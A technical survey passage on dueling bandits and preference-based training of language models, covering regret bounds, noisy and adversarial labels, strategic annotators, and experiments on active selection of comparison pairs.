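Weak regret can stop growing. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) introduced Winner Stays, which keeps showing the option with the best balance of wins and losses and replaces its opponents as they lose. Once that option is the true winner, testing others against it adds no weak regret. But the total can still be large. Wang and Ding's bound, which counts the rounds in which the winner doesn't appear, is proportional to K log(1/Δ)/Δ². With K = 10 options and a smallest margin of Δ = 0.1, that is about 2,300 rounds before any constant factors.

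Learning the Borda winner can incur far more regret. Suppose A and B split their comparisons evenly, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 80%. Their Borda scores, or average chances of beating the other options, are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C. The learner can't tell whether A or B has the higher score by comparing them with each other. It has to compare them with C, which it already knows to be poor, and each such round adds about 0.3 to its regret.

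If the best options' scores differ by ε, detecting the difference takes about K/ε² comparisons for K options. Each comparison adds substantial regret, so exploring adds about K/ε² in total. Giving up and picking the wrong option for T rounds adds about εT. The two are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of about K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, showing a slightly worse option adds only ε regret per round, so exploring adds about K/ε and the two balance at a regret of about √(KT).

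Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, studied preference matrices that can change arbitrarily from round to round. They measured regret against the single option with the highest total Borda score over the whole run. They proved that no learner can guarantee regret of a lower order than K^(1/3) T^(2/3), for K options and T rounds, and that their own learner comes within logarithmic factors of this bound. Their learner draws both options at random, favoring options that have done well but always reserving some probability for the rest. When it computes scores, it gives more weight to wins in rarely drawn pairs so that the estimates stay unbiased.

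The table shows how the different orders grow for ten options, leaving out constant factors and, for the Borda winner, logarithms:

| Target | Order of regret | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, every margin 0.1 | sum of (ln T)/Δ | 829 | 1,243 |
| Best fixed option in direct comparisons, changing preferences | √(KT) | 316 | 3,162 |
| Borda winner, changing preferences | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 1,000 | 21,544 |

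The constants in Saha and colleagues' regret bound are large enough to matter in practice. For ten options and 10,000 rounds, the full bound is about 7,900, and regret could never exceed 10,000. The guarantee only becomes useful in much longer runs.

Preferences can also change in the middle row, yet regret grows more slowly. Saha and Gaillard compare the fixed option directly with the two shown, so the learner never has to estimate how options perform against poor rivals. They run two ordinary bandit learners, one for each position, and reward each when its option wins. The expected regret of the pair is the average of the two learners' regrets. One algorithm of this kind achieves √(KT) regret when preferences change arbitrarily and logarithmic regret when they are fixed and have a Condorcet winner, without requiring advance knowledge of which case applies. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026),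 in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, extend the result to learners that show more than two options and receive only the winner as feedback.

### When nothing beats everything else

Suppose three equally large groups rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. This can't happen when all annotators share one set of utilities, because the option with the highest utility wins every comparison more than half the time. Cycles in pooled labels therefore suggest that annotators want different things, if there are enough labels to rule out chance.

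Several definitions of "best" still work. A Copeland winner beats the most other options, regardless of margin. A Borda winner always exists, and ties are possible under both definitions. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time against any single one. In the cycle, all three options tie under both Copeland and Borda, and the von Neumann winner picks each option a third of the time.

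Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it may differ from the Borda winner, as it did for the annotators who split 60 to 40 over A and B. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users choosing directly between the two would favour it. That is a good reason if the aim is to satisfy most users, but it doesn't account for how badly the option does with everyone else.

Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, give each user their own Condorcet winner and try to maximise the product of the users' utilities. If one option has utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two users and another has 0.5 for both, the averages are equal but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the second option is better. They prove that regret for this goal must grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3) min(K, D)^(1/3), where D is the number of users. A learner that aims to be fair to everyone must therefore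 explore more than one that looks for a single pooled Condorcet winner.

### Contexts and features

The best answer depends on the question, and the best ranking method may depend on the search. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner therefore sees this context before each choice. The usual assumption is that each option's utility in a given context is a weighted sum of d known features, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. What the learner finds out about the weights in one context then helps it in the next. Regret here is usually measured in lost utility rather than lost probability of winning.

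In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) prove a bound of order

κ d √T

leaving out logarithms. As before, κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). The number of options does not appear, so the bound holds for a million options as well as for ten. The number of features takes its place. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, d√T is larger than T until T exceeds d², or about 17 million rounds. Before that, the bound says nothing unless the useful features are far fewer.

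The factor κ reflects how flat the logistic curve is at large gaps. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) gives the inverse of the slope at a gap of z as 2 + e^z + e^(−z), so the bound grows exponentially with the range of utilities. But a learner that is doing well should rarely need comparisons with large gaps, because it shows mostly good options, which tend to be close in utility.

Di and colleagues used this to remove κ from the main term for logistic labels, leaving a power of the utility range. Their result needs utilities that are weighted sums of known features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, extend it to other kinds of reward model. Their learner first picks option a, the one with the highest estimated utility. It then chooses the opponent b with the largest value of

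(estimated utility of b) + 2 × (estimated lead of a over b − smallest plausible lead)

Suppose option a has an estimated utility of 5 and option b has 4. Then a leads by 1, but the labels also fit a model in which b leads by 0.5. The difference between those two estimates is 1.5, so b scores 4 + 2 × 1.5 = 7. Option c has an estimated utility of 0, and a's lead over c could be as small as 2 instead of 5, so c scores 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. Option a would score 5. The learner therefore shows b, although it is more uncertain about c. Option b has a higher estimated utility than c, and its comparison with a is on a steeper part of the curve.

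Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that rounds with large errors in the estimated gaps can still add exponentially large regret, but the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T. In the long run, the main term in the regret grows only as a power of the utility range. The paper does not test the method on language models, and each round requires searching through every reward model that fits the labels.

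### Online training of language models

Training a language model on fresh comparisons is much like a contextual dueling bandit. The prompt is the context, and the possible answers are the options. The developer shows an annotator two answers and updates the model from the label. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar, retraining their models about once a week on new comparisons.

Regret is a natural measure only if someone suffers from a poor answer. This is true of a chatbot that shows its users two answers, but a hired annotator gets the same pay whether the answers are good or bad. A developer who collects labels before release should aim for a good final model, so the methods for choosing informative comparisons fit better. Comparing the winner with itself adds no regret, but it is of no use to a chatbot, which would just show one answer. *Online LLM Personalization from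 Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) therefore requires two different options in every round. Even a learner that knows each user's utilities then loses the difference between the best and second-best options each time, so the paper subtracts this unavoidable loss before judging a method.

The number of possible answers is a harder obstacle. RUCB and double Thompson sampling keep a record for every pair of options, which is impossible for a language model because it has too many possible answers to list. Contextual methods avoid these records, but they still have to find the option with the highest score. A practical system can generate a few answers and choose among them, but then its regret can be low only if the model generates good answers. The guarantees also assume that the true utility function is among those the learner considers, which nobody can check for human preferences.

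Labels usually arrive in batches. If RUCB had to choose 1,000 comparisons in round 151 before seeing any of their results, it would choose A and B every time, although a few hundred labels would probably be enough to decide between them. Double Thompson sampling makes new draws for each comparison, so its choices vary, and Wu and Liu found it robust to delayed labels in simulations. With Saha and Gaillard's method, a developer can use any ordinary bandit learner that can handle both delays and changing rewards, and the learner's guarantee carries over.

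The annotator also changes from one round to the next. If each label comes from a random member of the same pool, the theory for preference matrices still holds, because the pool's average win probabilities are fixed. The theory based on features may not hold, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators may not fit any single Bradley-Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues showed. A learner could therefore become confident in utilities that describe none of the annotators.

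A changing pool of annotators is harder to learn from. Suppose 70% of weekday users prefer A to B, but only 30% of weekend users do. With equal traffic every day, A wins 59% of comparisons over the week and is the best fixed option. A learner with low regret against always choosing A could still show most weekend users the answer they like less. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) analyses a learner that combines the Winner Stays algorithm with a test for changes in preferences, which suits lasting shifts better than a weekly cycle. If users are identified, the learner can treat identity as part of the context and estimate separate utilities, as *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* does. The preferences used for learning in that paper are all simulated, so they are probably more consistent than those of real users.

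## What if some annotators are careless, dishonest or strategic?

The choice models and regret bounds described so far assume that annotators answer honestly, even if they sometimes make mistakes. A careless annotator clicks without reading, which flips some labels at random. A dishonest annotator flips the labels that will do the most damage. A strategic annotator misreports whenever that makes the system suit them better. A learner can correct for random flips if their rate is known. Dishonest and strategic annotators require it to limit how much any one label or person can change the result.

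### Labels flipped at random

Suppose annotators click at random 40% of the time. Half of those clicks go against their real choice, so the flip rate ε is 0.2, whichever pair they see. If attentive annotators would pick A over B 90% of the time, the share of labels for A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels underestimates the utility gap, and the error is worst for strong preferences:

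| True preference | Share of labels at ε = 0.2 | True utility gap | Fitted utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

As long as the probability ε that a label is flipped is below one half, the better option still wins most comparisons, so a learner that only has to identify the winner of each pair can ignore the flips and collect more labels. But if a reward model has to weigh one quality against another, the flips may lead it to give too little weight to whatever people care about most.

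If ε is known, the true share is easy to recover: (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 90%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build the same correction into the training loss. Let p be the model's predicted chance that A wins. The ordinary loss is L(A) = −ln p for a label that favours A and L(B) = −ln(1 − p) for one that favours B. The learner needs replacement losses R(A) and R(B) that equal the ordinary loss on the unflipped label when averaged over the flips:

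(1 − ε) R(A) + ε R(B) = L(A)

(1 − ε) R(B) + ε R(A) = L(B)

Solving these equations gives

R(A) = [(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

and R(B) is the same with A and B swapped. If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, L(A) is 0.105, R(A) is −0.627 and R(B) is 3.035. When the annotator really prefers A, the average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, as required.

The correction is right on average, but each label becomes a noisier guide. R(A) and R(B) differ by (L(B) − L(A))/(1 − 2ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches one half. The table shows the standard deviation of the corrected loss for one label when p is 0.9, and the number of labels needed relative to clean data according to Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound, which is 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

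| Flip rate | Standard deviation | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 25 times |
| 0.49 | 55 | 2,500 times |

Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, so the loss is (1 − ε) L(A) + ε L(B). With 74% of labels favouring A, the best-fitting prediction is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 64%, which is further from 90% than the 74% that the uncorrected loss would give. Smoothing does prevent overconfidence, which is a problem when most pairs have a single label, whereas the corrected loss makes it worse. R(A) keeps falling as p approaches one, so training pushes a flexible model towards ever greater certainty about labels that may be wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees avoid this by limiting the size of the model's weights.

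Crowd-BT instead puts the flips inside the choice model. Chowdhury and colleagues object that its loss does not equal the clean loss on average. This matters less than it may seem, because with enough labels the fit is still best at p = 90%, and the loss can't fall without limit.

They tested their method, robust DPO, on film reviews. GPT-2 Large completed the openings of reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied preferences for the more positive ones, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. The classifier then scored reviews from the trained models, with 1 as the most positive:

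| Training loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, flipped labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, flipped labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected, flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The task was easy because only sentiment mattered and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. The correction made less difference on Bai and colleagues' dialogue comparisons, with an assumed flip rate of 0.1. It improved Llama-2-7b's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

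Tests that flip labels at random can also overstate how well a correction works. They did so for Xia and colleagues' method, which worked less well on a real AI judge's errors.

Outside simulations, the learner has to estimate ε. A 74% split could mean a 90% preference with ε = 0.2 or a 74% preference with no flips. As with Crowd-BT, errors on obvious pairs help distinguish the two. Overestimating ε can produce impossible results. If the true rate is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, a 90% preference appears as 82% and is corrected to 103%. Using a single rate also ignores differences between careful and careless annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead filters and weights labels from unvetted users, using gaps in performance between models as a signal of each label's quality.

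### Flips chosen by an adversary

Di and colleagues designed their contextual dueling bandit to handle an adversary who sees both options and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. The adversary can flip at most C labels over T rounds.

A flipped label does the most damage where the learner has the least data. Take the learner with 400 labels on bullet points and none on worked examples, whose standard errors for the two weights were 0.1 and 2. One false label about bullet points would hardly matter, but one about worked examples could change the estimate considerably. Di and colleagues therefore give each label the weight

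min(1, α/s)

where s is roughly the standard error of the estimated utility gap before the label arrives, and α is a constant. If α is 0.2, a label on bullet points counts in full and the first label on worked examples counts as a tenth of a label. Later labels on worked examples count for more as s falls. Since the weight multiplied by s never exceeds α, C flips can shift the estimate by at most αC, measured relative to the learner's own uncertainty. Di and colleagues make α proportional to √d/C, where d is the number of features, so the adversary can add no more error than ordinary noise does.

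The resulting regret is of order

κ(d√T + dC)

with κ as before and leaving out logarithms. For ten features and a million rounds, and ignoring κ, d√T is 10,000. A thousand flips would add as much again. With 100,000 flips, or 10% of the labels, dC equals the number of rounds and the bound says nothing. In general, the share of flipped labels has to be well below 1/d for the guarantee to be useful. The method is therefore suited to a few malicious labels and is no substitute for a flip-rate correction when a fifth of all labels are careless.

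No learner can avoid the dC term in general. In Di and colleagues' proof, there are d options, one of which beats every other 75% of the time, while the others are equally good. The adversary can make the result look like a coin flip in up to C comparisons, and does so whenever the learner shows the best option. Each round shows two options, so after Cd/4 rounds the learner has filled Cd/2 places, and at least half of the options have appeared fewer than C times. If the best option is among them, the labels don't distinguish it from the rest. The learner has spent most of those rounds showing worse options, so its regret is proportional to dC.

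The learner also has to choose α without knowing C, so Di and colleagues have it plan for some maximum number of flips. If there are fewer, the regret bound still allows for the planned maximum. If there are more, regret may grow in proportion to T. Planning for about √T flips leaves the order of the bound unchanged, but planning for more weakens the guarantee when all the annotators turn out to be honest. Di and colleagues' version for logistic labels removes κ from the main term but not from the term with C, because an adversary can save its flips for lopsided comparisons.

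With finitely many options and a Condorcet winner, Saha and Gaillard prove that corruption adds only 2C to their regret bound, and their algorithm doesn't require C as an input. For ten options, margins of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 6,100 + 2C. The 2C term can't be compared directly with dC because C is defined differently. Saha and Gaillard count every changed result between the winner and another option in each round, including comparisons that the learner never shows. To hide the best of ten options, an adversary may therefore have to change up to nine results per round, whereas Di and colleagues' adversary sees the pair first and changes one result.

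Saha and Gaillard's experiments flipped answers at random at rates of 20% and 40%, so they are better evidence about carelessness than about attacks. Every method tested did much worse with more flips, and Saha and Gaillard's method kept the lowest regret. Flips at these rates would shrink a margin of 0.1 to 0.06 and 0.02, respectively, without changing which option wins.

### Annotators who misreport to get their way

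Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators. Call them Dana, who cares only about accuracy, and Eli, who cares only about friendliness. A system must adopt one of two styles. Style A scores 0.5 for both qualities, and style B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. The system picks the style with the highest total utility:

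| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Eli's true utility | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dana's utility if she pretends to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with Dana's false labels | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Dana gets style B by labelling as if she disliked friendliness as much as she liked accuracy. Her own utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. Her labels are consistent, so asking her the same questions again would not expose her.

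Ordinary pooling also rewards misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this to the Borda count that pooled reward models implicitly use. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators put A first, but B won with a total of 1.4 to A's 1.2. If half of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total drops to 1.1 and A wins.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for annotators with different preferences are not strategyproof. One of them maximises a cautious estimate of average utility. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce the true average almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

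Requiring strategyproofness can also lower average utility. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average, where k is the number of annotators. The proof treats the learner as a voting rule, which must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options to be strategyproof (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). Suppose the learner always follows the first of ten annotators, who values two options at 1 and 0.99. If the other nine value them at 0 and 1, the learner picks the first option, with an average utility of 0.1 instead of 0.999.

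Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, which Dana and Eli's system cannot do. They estimate each annotator's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If five annotators' weights on friendliness are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 8, the median is 1 and the average is 2. If the last annotator exaggerates and reports 80, the average rises to 16.4 but the median is still 1. An annotator above the median can change it only by reporting a value below it, which moves the median further from the weight they want.

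The learner has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, so a small incentive to lie remains. With d features and n labels per annotator, the possible gain is of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour. The loss in average utility is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and coverage. With ten features and 100 annotators, the second term is as large as the first until each annotator has given a million labels. Real losses may be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the formula suggests that the method needs many labels from each person.

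*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a system always chooses between two options, holding a separate vote on every choice is strategyproof. Each person's estimated utilities determine only which option they vote for, so exaggerating a preference has no effect. This is possible because each vote has only two options and the system can follow every result separately. A chatbot choosing among countless answers is a harder case. The analysis also takes reported utilities as given, while Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for errors in estimating them.

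Separate votes ignore how strongly people feel. In Shirali and colleagues' example, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that deeply offends the other 10%, and that answer would win the vote. Another strategyproof method, random dictatorship, picks one annotator at random and follows their preferences. Dana and Eli would then each get their favourite style half the time, for an average total of 0.875 instead of the 1 possible with honest labels.

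These results show what strategic annotators could achieve, but they don't measure how often annotators try. A hired annotator may not know how the developer combines labels or care about the finished system. Misreporting is more plausible among users who will be affected by the result. Some researchers have designed payments that make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real projects.

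### When honest minorities look like noise

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and nobody makes a mistake. A learner that assumes 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2) will wrongly correct the share for A to (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 100%, which removes the minority's preference from the estimate. Including the flips in the choice model has the same effect, because the model attributes every label for B to error.

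Di and colleagues' weights discriminate less in one respect, because they depend on the options and never on whether a label agrees with earlier ones. But the first labels on an unfamiliar subject get the least weight, and a minority may be the only people asking about that subject. The guarantee also assumes a single true utility function, so honest labels that reflect different utilities count only as flips. The median can similarly fail to reflect a minority's strong preference. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.1 although the average is −0.34.

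One option is to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves before discounting them for disagreeing with others. Ghafouri and colleagues want datasets to include such checks so that developers can distinguish people with unusual preferences from people with no stable preference. The checks protect a consistent minority, but also Dana. The PluriHarms ratings showed that such a filter isn't neutral either.

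Developers could also limit the harm to any person or group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total utility subject to such limits, which would protect the 10% who find an answer offensive. But the limits depend on how strongly people say they feel, so a group could gain by exaggerating. A method that ignores intensity removes this incentive, but it also removes the protection.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a compromise in which groups influence the system in proportion to their numbers. Manipulation is still possible, but the method limits what a group can gain from it according to the group's true share of the population. A small group would keep some influence but could not take over by lying. The method must infer the possible group sizes from the preference data, so how well it protects a minority depends on how much the labels reveal about that minority's size.

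## Does choosing the questions save labels in practice?

Choosing questions at random is a strong baseline for any acquisition rule. It needs no model or extra computation, and it gives an unbiased sample of the pool. Active learning can save many labels in theory, but the savings in recent experiments range from sixfold to none. The saving depends heavily on who supplied the labels and what the researchers trained with them.

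### A sixfold saving with an AI judge

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report one of the largest savings. Their pipeline treats each prompt as a round of a contextual dueling bandit:

1. Thirty open language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. A reward model with several output heads estimates every answer's utility. The average of the heads is the estimate, and their spread measures how uncertain it is.
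3. A selection method picks two of the thirty answers.
4. An annotator labels the pair.
5. After every 64 prompts, the reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection methods that both look for pairs in which one answer is much better than the other. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest optimistic lead, which is the top of one answer's plausible range minus the bottom of the other's. Suppose the estimated utilities are 3 ± 0.5 for answer A, 1 ± 0.5 for B and 1.5 ± 2 for C. A's optimistic lead is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 over B and 3.5 − (−0.5) = 4 over C, so the method compares A with C. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random utility from each answer's range and picks the answer with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest.

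The annotator was a language model, Qwen 3 235B. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. Melikidze and colleagues used each method to choose one pair for each of about 60,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO and, separately, trained a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model:

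| How the pair is chosen | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The claim that the pipeline needs as little as one sixth of the labels is based on this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match training on a full dataset chosen without active learning.

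The fine-tuning result looks solid, although more than half of DRTS's lead over random choice comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model judges the answers. In five repeats with different random seeds, DRTS gained 11.4 points on average and DeltaUCB 10.1, both still more than twice the figure for random choice. The reward-model result is less certain, because in the same repeats DRTS gained 27.7 points on average and DeltaUCB 28.2, almost the same as the 27.8 in the table for random choice.

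The method in the last row of the table uses no labels. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This produced the best fine-tuned model, so a wide gap in quality seems to have mattered more than the judge's label for each pair. The method did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, and its reward model was the weakest in the table. Still, before paying for labels on pairs with an obvious winner, a developer should check whether guessing the winner is good enough.

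### Why obvious comparisons can be useful

A pair with an obvious winner has a small p(1 − p), so its label provides little information about the utilities. But such a pair can still work well for fine-tuning, where the goal is to make a language model write better answers.

DPO pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, with strength 1 − q, where q is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the label. Training starts with q at 50% for every pair, because the model has not yet moved from its starting point. Labels on obvious pairs therefore push as hard as labels on close ones, and they are more often right. If the utility gap is 0.3, a Bradley-Terry annotator with β = 1 picks the better answer 57% of the time, so a hundred labels give 57 pushes in the right direction and 43 in the wrong one, a net of 14. If the gap is 3, a hundred labels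 give 95 right and 5 wrong, a net of 90.

Melikidze and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and their data fit it. In DRTS's pairs, the preferred answers scored 4.75 on average and the rejected ones 1.97. In double Thompson sampling's pairs, the averages were 4.86 and 4.58. Double Thompson sampling showed two good answers, as a bandit with low regret should, but training on its pairs helped less than training on random ones. A company that collects comparisons from its users may therefore have to choose between serving them well and gathering useful training data.

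A reward model may also have to rank answers that are nearly equal in quality. For that task, Zhao and Jun's rule selects almost the opposite of what DeltaUCB selects.

### When random choice does as well

Choosing pairs with large predicted gaps doesn't necessarily save labels in fine-tuning either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first selects the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The experiments used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers that the annotator compares. All the annotators were reward models or versions of GPT-5, and each experiment drew on 10,000 examples.

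The table shows how often the trained models beat their starting points on harmlessness, according to the judge used in each experiment. The figures are averages of three runs with the two stronger annotators:

| Annotator | Model in training | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
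| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random choice had a higher win rate than active choice in five of the six cases. But with GPT-5-mini as the annotator, active choice did slightly better on general benchmarks for all three models.

The results were different with two other reward models, DeBERTa and Beaver. Active choice led by 18 to 23 points in three of the six cases, mainly because some of the random runs had collapsed. Win rate is poor evidence in such cases. In one example, Gemma-2B gradually came to return only empty text, while its win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%. Accuracy on general benchmarks is a better guide. With Beaver's labels, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on this measure under random choice, with huge variation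 between runs, and lost nothing under active choice. Oh and colleagues conclude that active choice may stabilise fragile models but rarely reduces the number of labels needed.

Two differences between the studies might explain why large gaps helped in one and not in the other. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a single model wrote all the candidate answers, so they probably differed less than answers from thirty models. The studies also predicted the gap differently. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model, whereas Oh and colleagues used the model in training and measured how far training had already shifted the probabilities of the two answers. The pairs with the largest gaps by that measure are those the model already tells apart. If the label agrees with the model, q is above 50% and the push is weaker than usual. Neither study tested these explanations, and Oh and colleagues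 tried only one rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

Their active version also took 181 seconds for each round of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. This is a serious drawback when the annotator is a program, but it matters much less when people supply the labels. At $3 per hour for a graphics processor, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 14 cents, far less than a lawyer would charge for a single comparison.

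### From simulated annotators to people

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested active choice with both simulated and human labels. Annotators compared short segments of movement from twelve control tasks, such as making a robot walk or a robotic hand twirl a pen. The reward model was a small neural network. Each learner started with eight labels and requested labels for 60 more pairs from a pool of 150,000. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model and made mistakes on 5% to 15% of pairs.

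They compared five ways of tracking uncertainty about the network's weights, each with random queries and with queries chosen for expected information gain. The measure was the log-likelihood of held-out labels, which is higher when the reward model gives more probability to the choices that the annotator made. They averaged it over the whole run and rescaled it:

| How the learner tracks uncertainty | Gain from active choice | Statistically significant? |
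|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | Yes |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | Yes |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | Yes |
| Zhou and Biyik's method | 0.01 | No |
| Dropout | −0.02 | No |

Zhou and Biyik's method tracks 200 combinations of weights instead of every weight. It scored 0.05 higher than the five networks when both used active choice. Since active choice added only 0.01 to its score, it would still have beaten them with random queries. Improving the reward model therefore helped more here than improving the choice of questions. Active choice no longer helped the two best methods when the learner used uncertainty sampling or disagreement between models, instead of information gain, to choose queries.

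Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with labels from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted the held-out labels well, and none did better with active choice than with random choice. They attribute this to the workers wanting different things, which a model with a single set of utilities can't represent. That is plausible, but carelessness or unclear instructions could have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

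Simulations overstate the benefit of active learning because the simulated annotator follows the formula that the acquisition rule assumes. If two plausible reward models make opposite predictions about a pair, a Bradley-Terry annotator's label helps show which is right. But the models may disagree because the pair is strange, for example two clips in which the robot has fallen over in different ways. Random selection would rarely choose such a pair. If people have no real preference and guess, the label provides no information, but the learner treats it as strong evidence and becomes confident in one of the models for no good reason.

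Simulated annotators also share one set of utilities, and the held-out labels usually come from the same formula as the training labels. A model that fits the simulation is then certain to do well on the test.

AI judges can be almost as convenient. In Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, the judge scores each answer separately, and the higher score wins. Its labels therefore cannot contradict one another in a cycle or depend on which answer came first, as people's labels can. The judge agreed with people's preferences only 62.7% of the time on one benchmark, so the sixfold saving may not carry over to human annotators. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also warns that on very noisy datasets, different active methods are likely to perform about equally well.

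A gain is still possible with human labels. Zhao and Jun tested their rule on the dialogue comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues, revealing the stored human label whenever the learner requested a pair. They kept the test simple by training only a final layer on fixed features from Gemma 2, a small language model. They had the learner choose 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

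Reward models trained with their rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those trained on randomly selected questions. The rule also beat D-optimal design, which started well but then improved little, and uncertainty sampling, which started slowly but later almost caught up. Reward models trained with the rule were also better at picking the best of eight answers, as scored by two larger reward models. The lead over D-optimal design was small in that test, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Dual active learning had more mixed results on PRISM's human labels.

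### Practical obstacles

A learner has to choose its first questions with a model that has seen almost no labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the predicted gap is zero for every pair at the start, because training has not yet changed any probabilities. Uncertainty sampling has a similar problem, which probably explains its slow start in Zhao and Jun's test. D-optimal design can start with the options' features alone. Melikidze and colleagues avoided the problem by building their selector on a reward model that already ranked answers well. Their budget excludes the labels used to train that model, and a project in a new language or a specialist field may have no such model.

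Annotators also need time. Collecting 10,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 157 rounds. An AI judge can finish a round in minutes, but if people return each batch the next day, the project will take more than five months. Larger batches would be faster, but the learner would choose more of its questions with an outdated model.

Choosing from many candidates also requires generating them all. Thirty answers to each of 10,000 prompts make 300,000 answers, while a random design with 60,000 labels needs two answers per label, or 120,000. The pipeline therefore uses a sixth as many labels but two and a half times as many answers. Melikidze and colleagues report that a smaller pool can do nearly as well if its models are varied enough, which would reduce the number of answers needed.

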